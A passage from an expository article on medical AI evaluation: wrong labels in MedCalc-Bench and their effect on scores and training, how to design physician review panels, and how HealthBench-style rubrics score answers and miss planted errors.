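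In the 13 cases where the new label didn't match, the physician's answer isn't necessarily right. Only one physician reviewed each case, so the study can't show how often a colleague would have reached a different number. The physicians' comments suggest that this would happen fairly often, because many notes cover weeks or months of treatment and the question doesn't specify a date. A patient's severity score can differ between arrival, the worst point of the illness and discharge, and each score would be a correct answer.

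### How wrong labels change scores and rankings

The effect on a model's score depends on how often the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Let a be the model's accuracy on correctly labelled questions, e the share of questions with a wrong label, and q the chance that the model reproduces a wrong label. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + qe

Here is a hypothetical comparison with e = 0.27:

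| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly labelled questions (a) | 90% | 85% |
| Chance of reproducing a wrong label (q) | 5% | 30% |
| Points from correct labels, a(1 − e) | 65.7 | 62.1 |
| Points from wrong labels, qe | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| Measured accuracy | 67% | 70% |

Model A ranks second even though it is five points better than model B. Both models score far below their real accuracy, but the ranking reverses only because B shares more of the key's mistakes. To overtake A, B needs a q about 14 points higher than A's.

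A model could plausibly match the wrong labels in MedCalc-Bench. If it is related to GPT-4, it might misread notes the way GPT-4 did. Its developer might also have trained it on the benchmark's own training cases, whose labels came from the same scripts. The published scores are consistent with this. If 27% of the labels are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 73%. The highest published result that Krohn-Grimberghe collected is 74%, for a system trained on the benchmark's training set. It may simply be a good system, and the true share of wrong labels may be lower than 27%, but a score above 73% is a reason to ask whether the system learned errors in the labels.

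The net effect is a lower score for most strong models. The score drops by e(a − q), so with e = 0.27, Model A loses 23 points. A weaker model that gets 60% of the correctly labelled questions right, with the same q of 5%, loses 15 points. Better models therefore tend to lose more, which narrows the gaps between models.

Evaluators can check whether a published ranking depends on label errors by rescoring the stored answers with a corrected key. They need to rerun the models only if the corrected key includes answers that the original instructions didn't allow, such as "not computable".

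### Wrong labels as training material

Developers also train models on benchmark labels, so models can learn the errors in those labels. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, a program rewards the attempts that match the reference answer, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

Ye and colleagues tested the effect on two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. Both copies trained on the same 4,593 cases in the same order, with the same settings. One received rewards for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recomputed ones.

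On the 887 test cases with recomputed labels, the copy trained on recomputed labels scored 71.4% and the copy trained on the original labels scored 62.6%. Only the training labels differed, so they explain the whole gap. The copy trained on recomputed labels also led under all nine combinations of training settings that the researchers tried. However, the same process produced that copy's training labels and the answer key, which gave it an advantage apart from any improvement in medical accuracy. For example, the answer to 66 of the 887 cases (7.4%) is "not computable". The original labels always give a value, so the copy trained on them was never rewarded for abstaining and probably learned not to. Those cases could account for much of the gap.

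The advantage nearly disappeared on other tests. Ye and colleagues tried both copies on MedQA and on two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, with two settings for each. The copy trained on recomputed labels scored higher in all six comparisons, but by only 0.2 to 1.9 points. They suggest that a small model has limited capacity to transfer what it learned to different tasks. That could explain the result on MedQA, but the other two tests use the same kind of medical calculation. It seems more likely that a good part of the original gap came from learning the conventions of one answer key. The experiment still shows that labels shape what a model learns, but it's weaker evidence that the corrected labels made the model much better at medical calculation.

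The training method also helps explain why some wrong labels do more damage than others. The program compares the reward for each of eight attempts at a question with the average for all eight. Suppose the label is wrong and two attempts match it. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, those two get 1 and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then reinforces the two wrong attempts (+0.75 each) and discourages the other six (−0.25 each), including any that were correct. If no attempt matches the label, all eight rewards are equal and the question has almost no effect on training.

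An isolated error, such as using a haemoglobin value in place of albumin, is hard for the model to reproduce, so it mostly wastes a question. A faulty script is more harmful because it repeats the same mistake across patients, and the model can learn the pattern and be rewarded for it. This may be why changing about a quarter of the labels shifted accuracy on the 887 cases by only about nine points.

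### "Not computable" as a correct answer

An evaluation should keep some questions that have no answer, because clinicians often meet them and a system that invents a number can do harm. For example, a blood test may be missing, or someone may ask for a score that isn't valid for that patient. Ye and colleagues kept such questions with "not computable" as the reference answer, told the models that "unknown" was an acceptable reply, and gave credit for abstaining only on those questions.

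The key then needs a rule about missing information. In a checklist score, clinicians often count a symptom as absent if the note doesn't mention it, but they can't do the same with a sodium level. Ye and colleagues told their agents to abstain only if a required item was clearly missing and they could not reasonably infer it. Two careful readers could apply that instruction differently, so it would help to specify which items a reader may assume for each calculator.

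A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model abstains at the right times. For example, two models could both score 890 out of 1,000 on a test with 930 answerable questions and 70 unanswerable ones. The first might abstain on 60 of the unanswerable questions and 100 of the answerable ones, and answer the other 830 answerable questions correctly. The second might never abstain and get 890 of the answerable questions right. The first model would create extra work for staff, while the second would give 70 patients a meaningless number. Evaluators should report the abstention rate separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

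### Deciding which labels physicians should check

Few teams can pay physicians to recalculate a thousand scores, so the scripts are a good place to start. There are only 55, and correcting one repairs every case that uses it. In an audit published in March 2026, Krohn-Grimberghe, working alone with help from several language models, compared all 55 with their clinical sources and reported more than 20 errors. In the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds points for chronic illnesses, a misspelling of "liver disease" in the code meant that no patient received points for it. In another script, a mismatch between two names removed the points for chronic illness from APACHE-II, a severity score for intensive care.

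For errors in individual cases, physician review is most useful on disputed labels. Ye and colleagues ranked cases by how much the old and new labels disagreed, counting any "not computable" label as the maximum disagreement. They read the agents' reasoning when a physician's answer differed from the recomputed label, to find out why. If the cause was a misunderstood scoring rule, they also corrected the other cases that used the same calculator, so a single answer from a physician could fix several labels.

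A targeted search finds errors efficiently but can't measure how common they are. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a non-medical benchmark about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system answered confidently but got no credit for. It acknowledges that the overall error rate is still unknown and that a random audit would establish it. The reviewers left about 95 further answers unchanged because they couldn't prove them wrong, although a capable system disagreed with them.

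Reviewing only the cases where the old and new labels disagree will miss any errors the two labels share. Physicians can catch some of these errors by spending part of their time on randomly chosen cases, including ones where the labels agree. Even a small sample is useful. If physicians check 60 randomly chosen cases where the labels agree and find no errors, the error rate among all such cases is probably below 5%.

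Random samples from each group can then be combined into an estimate for the whole benchmark by weighting each group by its size. Suppose that physicians find wrong original labels in 80% of a sample from MedCalc-Bench's 286 disputed cases, 40% from the 160 undecided ones and 3% from the 601 where the labels agree. These percentages are invented, but the group sizes are real. The estimated number of wrong labels is

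0.80 × 286 + 0.40 × 160 + 0.03 × 601 ≈ 311

or about 30% of the test set. The undecided group contributes 64 of those errors, and Ye and colleagues' physicians didn't sample it at all.

### Later versions and changing guidelines

MedCalc-Bench's developers have since released three revisions, versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025 and MedCalc-Bench Verified in December. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test cases and annotations. The release notes are short, so it is hard to tell how much of any change in scores comes from better labels and how much from different questions.

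Scores can differ greatly between the two versions. Ye and colleagues ran two Anthropic models from 2025 on both, with access to Python. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 50.7% on the original and 65.3% on version 1.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% and 80.5%. In January 2026, Anthropic had published scores of 47.9% and 54.4% for these models without specifying the version. These lower scores suggest that it used the original, although its Sonnet score is still about eight points below what Ye and colleagues measured on that version. A reader who compared Anthropic's scores with a competitor's result on version 1.2 could easily mistake a difference between the versions for a difference in ability, which is one reason to report the version with every score.

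The Verified version still contains errors. Krohn-Grimberghe tested it with GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, and passed the 198 cases it got wrong to the stronger GPT-5.2-Thinking, which solved 140 of them. He attributed 29 of the remaining 58 to likely model errors and 19 to faults in the labels or the scoring, and found 10 too ambiguous to decide. The 19 faults amount to under 2% of the 1,100 cases, a great improvement on the original. But he looked for faults only where both models had failed, so the count excludes wrong labels that either model matched. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, from October 2026, nevertheless uses a corrected release as its main benchmark and keeps to one fixed version.

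Even a correct answer key will go out of date as medical standards change. Some of Krohn-Grimberghe's corrections replace an older formula with a newer one, such as an earlier score of liver disease severity with MELD 3.0, so the original label may have been right under the earlier standard. Opioid dosing has changed in a similar way. Doctors convert opioid doses to morphine equivalents to judge the risk of overdose. Under older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, they multiplied a daily methadone dose above 60 mg by 12. The current guidance uses 4.7 and warns that the conversion is unreliable at higher doses. For a patient who takes 80 mg a day, the morphine equivalent is 960 mg under the old rule and 376 mg under the new one. Ye and colleagues point out that some US states still appear to follow the older conversion factors, so a question about this patient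 has no single correct answer unless it specifies which guideline to use.

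## Setting up physician review

How well physicians' ratings serve as a reference standard depends on choices the evaluator makes before rating begins, such as how many physicians judge each case. The MedCalc-Bench audit used only one physician per case.

### Choosing the reviewers

Reviewers need to know the setting where people will use the system. A reviewer in London may accept advice to use a drug that rural Kenyan clinics don't stock, but a local physician would mark it down. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 questions from Kenyan nurses. Its six reviewers were family physicians who had practised in Kenya for 10 to 16 years.

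A panel that covers several regions needs enough physicians in each. Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, asked 52 physicians to rank answers from GPT-4.0, Meta AI and a verified physician. They report that Meta AI was slightly ahead in Europe, but only one participant practised there, and each participant ranked answers to only three questions.

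Seniority affects how many mistakes a reviewer catches. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a test with errors planted in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. A large panel can still be mostly junior. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) recruited 160 physicians from 14 specialties, but 90% were residents, and nearly half were in their first or second year. Junior doctors may be able to check a dose against a guideline, but judging whether a frail patient can safely stay at home takes more experience.

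The people who built or tested the system shouldn't sit on the panel. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the author and two independent clinicians labelled the same 50 items. The author agreed with one clinician on 47 of them, while the two clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47). A majority vote among the three would almost always match the author's labels, so the paper relies mainly on the two independent clinicians.

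### How many physicians per answer

Two physicians per answer are enough to measure disagreement, but they may split on a yes-or-no question. A third physician can break the tie, and evaluators can save time by calling in the third only when the first two differ.

For numerical ratings, averaging over several physicians makes the result more reliable. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated every answer, and the intraclass correlation of their average ranged from 0.748 for instructions on taking a medicine to 0.940 for the Western diagnosis. These figures describe the average of five ratings, and a single rating is less reliable. If r is the reliability of one physician, the reliability of an average of k physicians is

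kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Working backwards from the published figures gives these estimates:

| Physicians per answer | Instructions on taking a medicine | Western diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

A third physician adds little to ratings of the diagnosis but a good deal to ratings of the instructions. The right number of ratings per answer also depends on their purpose. If physicians have time for 600 ratings and the goal is to compare two models' average scores, they should usually cover many answers with one or two ratings each. Fewer answers with more ratings each will work better when the goal is to label individual answers, for instance to test an LLM judge against those labels.

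### What the reviewers see

Reviewers need the information that a good answer depends on. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated models' answers to patients' online posts with the original post alongside. For *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an oncologist had the patient's record but not the reference labels. The oncologist saw only answers that an automated grader had marked wrong and pairs in which the model had contradicted itself. Reviewing these cases is a reasonable way to find out how serious the known errors are, but finding missed errors also requires a random sample, as it does when checking reference answers.

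Long answers are hard to check as a whole. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students and AI researchers check chatbot replies to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. The reviewers rated each reply overall, then checked it section by section. GPT-5 was then used to look for further errors, and medical experts and fact-checkers separately examined the disputed sections. Most of the longer replies with a perfect average accuracy rating still had an error in at least one section. Asking reviewers to judge each section, and to judge possible harm separately, makes them less likely to overlook a bad instruction in a reply that seems good overall.

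In section-by-section review, a typical first-round reviewer still found only about 20% of the errors that the later review confirmed, and the medical professionals also missed most of them. The 20% probably understates reviewers' performance a little, because the later reviewers also counted some missing information and faulty citations, which the first-round instructions largely excluded. But many of the missed errors were important. In 35% of their initial judgments, the medical experts saw a major error in the section.

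### Hiding the model and the automated score

Reviewers should not know which model wrote an answer, since they may expect more of a famous one. Even with the name removed, the style often reveals the source, especially when a study compares models with people. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of experience each recognised at least 69 of 70 chatbot answers as the work of AI. The chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians' answers. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* cites another experiment, in which participants identified 73% of the GPT messages but only 50% of the human ones.

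Mwaniki and colleagues had the same difficulty. They concealed the source of each answer, but the clinicians wrote a median of 100 words and the models wrote between 377 and 1,015. The clinicians also scored far lower on including critical information (2.58 out of 5, compared with at least 4.16 for every model). Length probably explains part of that gap. The clinicians were advising nurses and could assume the nurses knew the basics. Evaluators can reduce the problem by giving every source the same length limit and measure what remains by asking reviewers to guess who wrote each answer.

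Physicians may also favour longer answers when every answer comes from a model. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 choices from clinicians who asked their own questions and compared answers from two unnamed models. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Of the clinicians' 153 explanations, about a third mentioned depth and detail, and only a fifth mentioned accuracy. The longer answers may have been more useful, so this doesn't prove a bias. Length no longer predicted the choices once the analysis accounted for the model and for formatting such as lists and bold text. The overall ranking barely changed after this adjustment, although the leading model dropped to third. But doctors in *Editing with AI* (2025) complained that the model took several paragraphs to say what would fit in a sentence or two.

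The evidence for hiding automated scores is stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in the advice for half of one group's cases, and that group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

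Neither experiment involved grading a model's answers, but a reviewer who sees an LLM judge's score first is in a similar position. If the judge missed an error, the reviewer may miss it too, and the study will report excellent agreement between them.

A judge's comments can help reviewers find errors, as long as the reviewers record their own verdict first. Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators assessed each section before reading comments from earlier reviewers and GPT-5, and the medical experts could then revise their answers. Some experts reported an error only after reading the comments. They may have noticed a real error or been persuaded by a mistaken comment. Keeping both verdicts lets evaluators see how often comments change a verdict. Adding a few deliberately unfounded comments would show how readily reviewers accept them.

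Random order prevents one model's answers from always coming first, or always coming last, when reviewers are tired. Physicians very likely tire over hundreds of answers, but these studies can't show how much this matters. Cecil and Freedman note that their data don't separate fatigue and slips from real disagreement. Evaluators can test for fatigue by repeating some answers later in the review and checking whether the same physician rates them the same way.

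### Training and testing the panel

Before the review starts, the physicians should rate some practice answers and discuss their differences. Mwaniki and colleagues' panel went through the rating categories together and discussed any unclear ratings. Written instructions should settle predictable borderline cases. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* instructed physicians to mark partly correct answers as incorrect and to use the sample answer only for orientation.

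Reviewers can still disagree after practice. In Mwaniki and colleagues' study, agreement between paired reviewers, measured by a kappa that counted large differences more than small ones, ranged from −0.10 to 0.55 across categories and sources. Kappa may have been low partly because the models' ratings clustered near the top of the scale. Agreement also doesn't fully show whether training worked, because a panel can learn to apply the same mistaken rule.

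Planted errors test whether reviewers notice important mistakes. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI drafts of replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to address the errors adequately. They might have been more alert if their only task had been to look for errors.

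Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a missing allergy warning. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

### Why physicians disagree on HealthBench

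HealthBench includes physicians' yes-or-no judgments about whether a model's reply met a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments from 186 physicians. At least two physicians judged each pair of reply and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

Borgohain and Mariathas first asked what accounts for the variation in the yes-or-no answers:

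| Source of variation | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% | Few physicians are much stricter or more lenient than the rest across all cases |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria much more often than others |
| Everything else | 81.8% | Differences between replies, individual readings of a reply, and chance |

The 2.4% means that removing the strictest and most lenient reviewers won't help much. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the votes of seven unusual physicians, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. The 2.4% doesn't mean that physicians are interchangeable, since two physicians can say "yes" equally often overall and still disagree about many individual replies.

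Which criterion is being graded predicts whether a reply passes better than it predicts whether physicians will agree. It accounts for only about 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting a few troublesome criteria probably wouldn't resolve most disputes.

The remaining 81.8%, which Borgohain and Mariathas treat as case-specific disagreement, also includes differences between good and bad replies that the physicians agreed on, because the calculation has no separate term for the quality of each reply. A rough estimate can separate the two. Two physicians judging the same case differ about 22% of the time. Since 77% of all judgments are "yes", two judgments taken at random from the whole set would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35% of the time. Dividing 22 by 35 suggests that a little over 60% of the variation comes from physicians judging the same case differently. So about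 60 of the 81.8 points are disagreement, and about 22 are real differences between replies.

Missing information was one of the few features that predicted disagreement. A separate group of physicians had sorted some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. The reviewers disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. The disagreement rate was therefore about twice as high in the first group, while the odds of disagreement (disputed cases divided by undisputed ones) were about 2.55 times as high, at 0.39 compared with 0.15.

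When the only uncertainty was that the medical evidence doesn't settle the question, physicians disagreed on 13.4% of cases, almost the same as with no uncertainty. This may be because physicians can agree that a reply should admit the evidence is unclear. Missing information can be harder to agree on. If a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's weight, one physician may accept a general answer while another insists that the model ask first.

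Evaluators can act on this by adding missing details to the conversation or stating in the criterion that the model should ask for them. This is unlikely to reduce disagreement dramatically, because the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the criteria used with each type of conversation, so the criteria may account for some of the difference.

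### Ground truth when experts split

Some disputes have a factual answer. If a laboratory result is in the record, a physician who overlooked it was wrong. In other disputes, such as whether a patient with mild symptoms needs an appointment this week, the "ground truth" may be only the panel's opinion. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes this point about classifying bone marrow cells, where trained pathologists often differ. If a majority vote supplied the labels, a model with 94% accuracy agreed with the majority 94% of the time, but it may not have been right about 94% of the patients.

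The simplest way to settle disputes is a majority vote. It adds little work, gives no individual the final word, and cancels out isolated mistakes. If three physicians are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But voting works badly for errors that most reviewers overlook. If each physician has a 20% chance of noticing an error, two or more of the three will notice it only about 10% of the time, so the majority does worse than one physician alone. At least one will notice it 49% of the time, so for safety problems a single flag should be enough to trigger a closer look.

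Some panels give senior members' votes more weight. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), two senior stroke physicians had a weight of 0.7 each, and four medical students had 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The students could not outvote the seniors when both seniors agreed, but they decided yes-or-no questions on which the seniors split, with a tie possible if the most advanced student opposed the other three.

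Adjudication adds further expert review, and its main advantage is that someone can go back to the evidence and hear both arguments. Mwaniki and colleagues had reviewers meet to discuss any ratings more than one point apart, and a third reviewer decided if they still disagreed. When ratings differed by one point, they kept the lower score. This is a cautious choice for safety, but it lowers the average, especially for answers that reviewers disagree about.

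An adjudicator can also be wrong. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that an adjudicator's label is just another expert's opinion, since a different adjudicator might have chosen differently. Cecil and Freedman's data support this. When two medical experts adjudicated the same section, they disagreed in 22 of 114 cases, and both found no error in only two cases.

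The alternative is to keep every physician's rating. If three of five physicians call an answer safe, it is recorded as 60% safe rather than simply "safe". This preserves the difference between a model that contradicts every physician and one that agrees with a sizeable minority. It also shows how high a model could reasonably score. According to Elangovan and colleagues, if physicians split 60 to 40 on every question, another physician will match the majority about 60% of the time. That physician's chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 questions is less than 1 in 50,000.

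Elangovan and colleagues show how divided cases can hide a weak model. Five radiologists labelled 500 chest X-rays for findings such as tubes and other support devices, and three more radiologists and several models then read the same images. The results for support devices were:

| Agreement among the five | X-rays | Gemini 3 accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to two | 50 | 62% | 67% |
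| Four to one | 105 | 77% | 90% |
| Unanimous | 345 | 72% | 98% |

The model looks almost as good as the radiologists on the images with the most disagreement, but it is 26 points behind where the right answer is clear. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement. Evaluators should report both the divided and the clear cases, because dropping the divided ones would leave mostly easy cases.

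It makes sense to store every individual rating, whichever method produces the headline score, because the ratings can't be recovered from a majority verdict. Adjudication is worthwhile for factual disputes and possible harm, but forcing a verdict adds little when competent physicians simply prefer different approaches.

### Whether physicians are too inconsistent

If physicians disagree on more than a fifth of cases, a sceptic may question using them as the standard, particularly when software gives more consistent ratings. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of disagreement.

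Some disagreement between physicians is random. A physician may misread a line or change their mind from one day to the next. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so the random share there is unknown. Random disagreement is a reason to use more physicians, because averaging their judgments reduces it.

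Shared errors are more dangerous because they look like agreement. If a whole panel believes an outdated rule or overlooks the same missing warning, adding similar physicians will only make the panel more confident. In Cecil and Freedman's study, the first-round reviewers agreed unanimously on 77% of the sections that made a claim, but they agreed on an error in only six sections. To look for shared errors, evaluators can plant mistakes, compare the panel's judgments with published guidelines and patient outcomes, and bring in reviewers from elsewhere. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the two most senior panels re-examined 20 cases where the models' consensus differed most from the original physicians' diagnosis, on the understanding that either side could be wrong.

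Physicians can also disagree because a case can have more than one reasonable course of action. One may refer a patient early while another waits a week, or they may follow different national guidelines. Averaging their views can produce a standard that no physician holds. A benchmark can avoid this by specifying the setting and guideline in the question, or by accepting more than one answer.

Software can rate answers more consistently than physicians and still be wrong, because it can repeat the same mistake every time. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* found that all four LLM judges were more permissive than the stricter of the two clinicians. Physician ratings are imperfect too, but evaluators can measure many of their flaws and correct for some.

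### Sample sizes for rare harm

Suppose that physicians review 300 answers and find no dangerous ones. The true rate of dangerous answers could still be about 1%. If it is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or just under 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same result: if there are no events in n cases, the upper 95% limit is about 3 ÷ n. For a service that answers 10,000 questions a month, a rate of 1% would mean 100 dangerous answers a month.

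| Answers reviewed, none dangerous | Rate that remains possible | Physician hours, two reviewers at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 33 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 333 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The rule assumes a random sample of separate cases from the intended use. Three hundred answers to 30 questions provide less evidence than 300 separate cases, because answers to the same question tend to go wrong together. One dangerous answer in 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

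The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous answer. If the panel catches only 80% of planted errors, the limit for 300 clean reviews rises to 3 ÷ (300 × 0.8), or 1.25%. If it catches only 20%, the limit is 5%. Raising the catch rate from 20% to 80% would therefore lower the limit as much as collecting four times as many clean reviews.

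## Writing and testing a scoring rubric

A physician panel that grades answers directly has to grade a new set for every new model. If physicians write a rubric instead, they write it only once, and an LLM judge can then apply it to any number of answers. But the judge checks only what the rubric lists, so an error that no physician anticipated may not affect the score.

### Building HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

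A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties produced the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench. Most of the conversations resemble a patient's exchange with a chatbot. *Health-SCORE* (2026) lists their seven themes: emergency referrals, asking for missing context, responding under uncertainty, global health, health data tasks, depth of response, and communication suited to the user's expertise.

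For each conversation, a physician wrote criteria that apply only to that case. The rubrics also draw on 34 general criteria, such as one about emergency referral, that recur across conversations. Physicians wrote these in advance and attached one to a conversation only if at least two in three agreed it was relevant. Farrow and colleagues count 57,237 criteria, about 11 per conversation, of which 14% are general. *ClinConsensus* (2026) gives a total of 48,562, probably because it counts each shared criterion only once. Many criteria describe mistakes. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, about 30% of the criteria named content an answer should avoid.

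HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, covers work by clinicians. Its 525 tasks come from 190 physicians in more than 50 countries and are based on real clinical queries. Some ask for help with a diagnosis or treatment, some for a document such as a clinical note, and others for a summary of the evidence. Its rubrics are much shorter than HealthBench's, with about two criteria per task and 1,135 in total. OpenAI also changed the judge from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4.

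### Adding up the points

Here is an invented rubric in HealthBench's style for a patient who has just been prescribed levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid and asks how to take it:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A |
|---|---|---|
| Says to take it on an empty stomach | 6 | Met |
| Says to keep calcium and iron supplements at least four hours apart from it | 5 | Met |
| Mentions a blood test after six to eight weeks | 4 | Met |
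| Asks about pregnancy and other medicines | 3 | Not met |
| Says to get urgent help for chest pain or a racing heart | 2 | Met |
| Says to stop the tablets once symptoms improve | −8 | Not met |

Reply A earns 17 of the 20 positive points, for a score of 0.85. Reply B meets all five positive criteria but also tells the patient to stop the tablets, so it scores (20 − 8) ÷ 20, or 0.60. Reply C meets only the first criterion and gives the same bad advice, so it scores (6 − 8) ÷ 20, or −0.10.

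HealthBench averages these scores over all conversations and then limits the average to between 0 and 1, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). If the three replies came from three conversations, the average would be 0.45. Setting Reply C's negative score to zero first would raise it to 0.48. LiveMedBench, a benchmark built from online medical cases, limits each case's score separately, so a very bad reply lowers a model's overall score less there than on HealthBench. HealthBench Professional also limits only the final average, but *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that this benchmark first adjusts each score for the length of the reply.

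Every conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has. The four-point blood test is worth a fifth of the available points here, but it would be worth only 4% in a conversation with 100 positive points. With two criteria per task, as in HealthBench Professional, one mistake by the judge can easily change a task's score by half.

Good content can also offset dangerous content in the score, as in Reply B. Some developers limit this. *ClinConsensus* requires an answer to meet a minimum share of the criteria. *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, gives 6 points for passing one safety criterion and takes away 5 for failing it, but takes away only 1 for a formatting fault.

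The points should also reflect what matters most to the patient. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, calculate how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails one essential criterion and does everything else right:

share kept = 1 − |points for that criterion| ÷ (total positive points − total negative points)

The levothyroxine scores can range from −8 to 20, a span of 28 points. If physicians consider the warning about chest pain essential, an otherwise perfect answer that omits it still scores 1 − 2/28, or 93%, which suggests that two points for the warning are too few. Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. But their "expert panel" consisted of five characters played by GPT-5.5, and the rubrics came from general benchmarks of professional and computing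 tasks. Their result is a good reason to have physicians check the points in a medical rubric, but it doesn't show how often those points are wrong.

Better weights can't penalize an error that no criterion covers. Suppose Reply A also says, "A common starting dose is 50 micrograms a day." Changing the dose to 5,000 micrograms would make the advice dangerous, but the reply would still meet the same four criteria and earn 17 of 20 points.

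### Planting one error at a time

To find out how often this happens, Farrow and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed by a single error. They started with o3's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and 13 types of error that medical language models are known to make. Two models identified which types could apply to each answer. When they agreed on a type, a third model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, inserted that error and changed as little else as possible. A program checked the size of the edit, and another model checked that the error was present, read naturally and could affect the patient's care. This produced 1,921 pairs from 458 questions. GPT-4.1 graded each answer separately, using the original HealthBench rubric.

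The researchers also asked clinicians whether the errors mattered. Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) looked at 117 pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. One altered answer recommended aspirin for a child with an ear infection, and both reviewers objected. Reviewers disagreed about an answer on hair transplants that attached an invented study to a correct statistic. One thought the false citation might persuade a patient to consent, while the other thought it would change nothing.

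The reviewers saw the changed words highlighted and only had to say whether the error *could* change care, so 80.3% probably overestimates how many errors would do so in practice. Even so, most of the errors were more than cosmetic.

The most common result was a tie. The original answer scored higher in 31.1% of pairs, the two scores were equal in 57.7%, and the altered answer scored higher in 11.2%. Farrow and colleagues summarise this with a measure called paired AUROC:

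paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

A rubric gets 1 if it always favours the original answer and 0.5 if it doesn't distinguish between the answers, whether it ties every pair or picks winners at random. HealthBench's result was 0.599. Half of the ties count as successes, so it may have identified the better answer in less than 60% of pairs.

The altered answer won in 11.2% of pairs. Some of these reversals probably happened because the judge decided the same criterion differently on the two occasions. In others, the error may have satisfied a criterion, as when needless advice to call an ambulance meets a criterion about urgent care. If inconsistent judging lowers scores as often as it raises them, it also explains some of the 31.1% of pairs in which the original won. The difference between the two figures, about 20% of pairs, is therefore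 a better estimate than 31.1% of how often the error lowered the score.

HealthBench Professional did worse, with ties in 89.2% of pairs and a paired AUROC of 0.516. LiveMedBench was in between, at 0.544.

The experiment shows that a HealthBench score can stay the same when an answer contains a dangerous error. It can't show how often o3 makes such errors, because the errors were artificial and nobody checked the original answers for mistakes.

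### Why wrong doses escape

Some types of error were much easier to detect than others:

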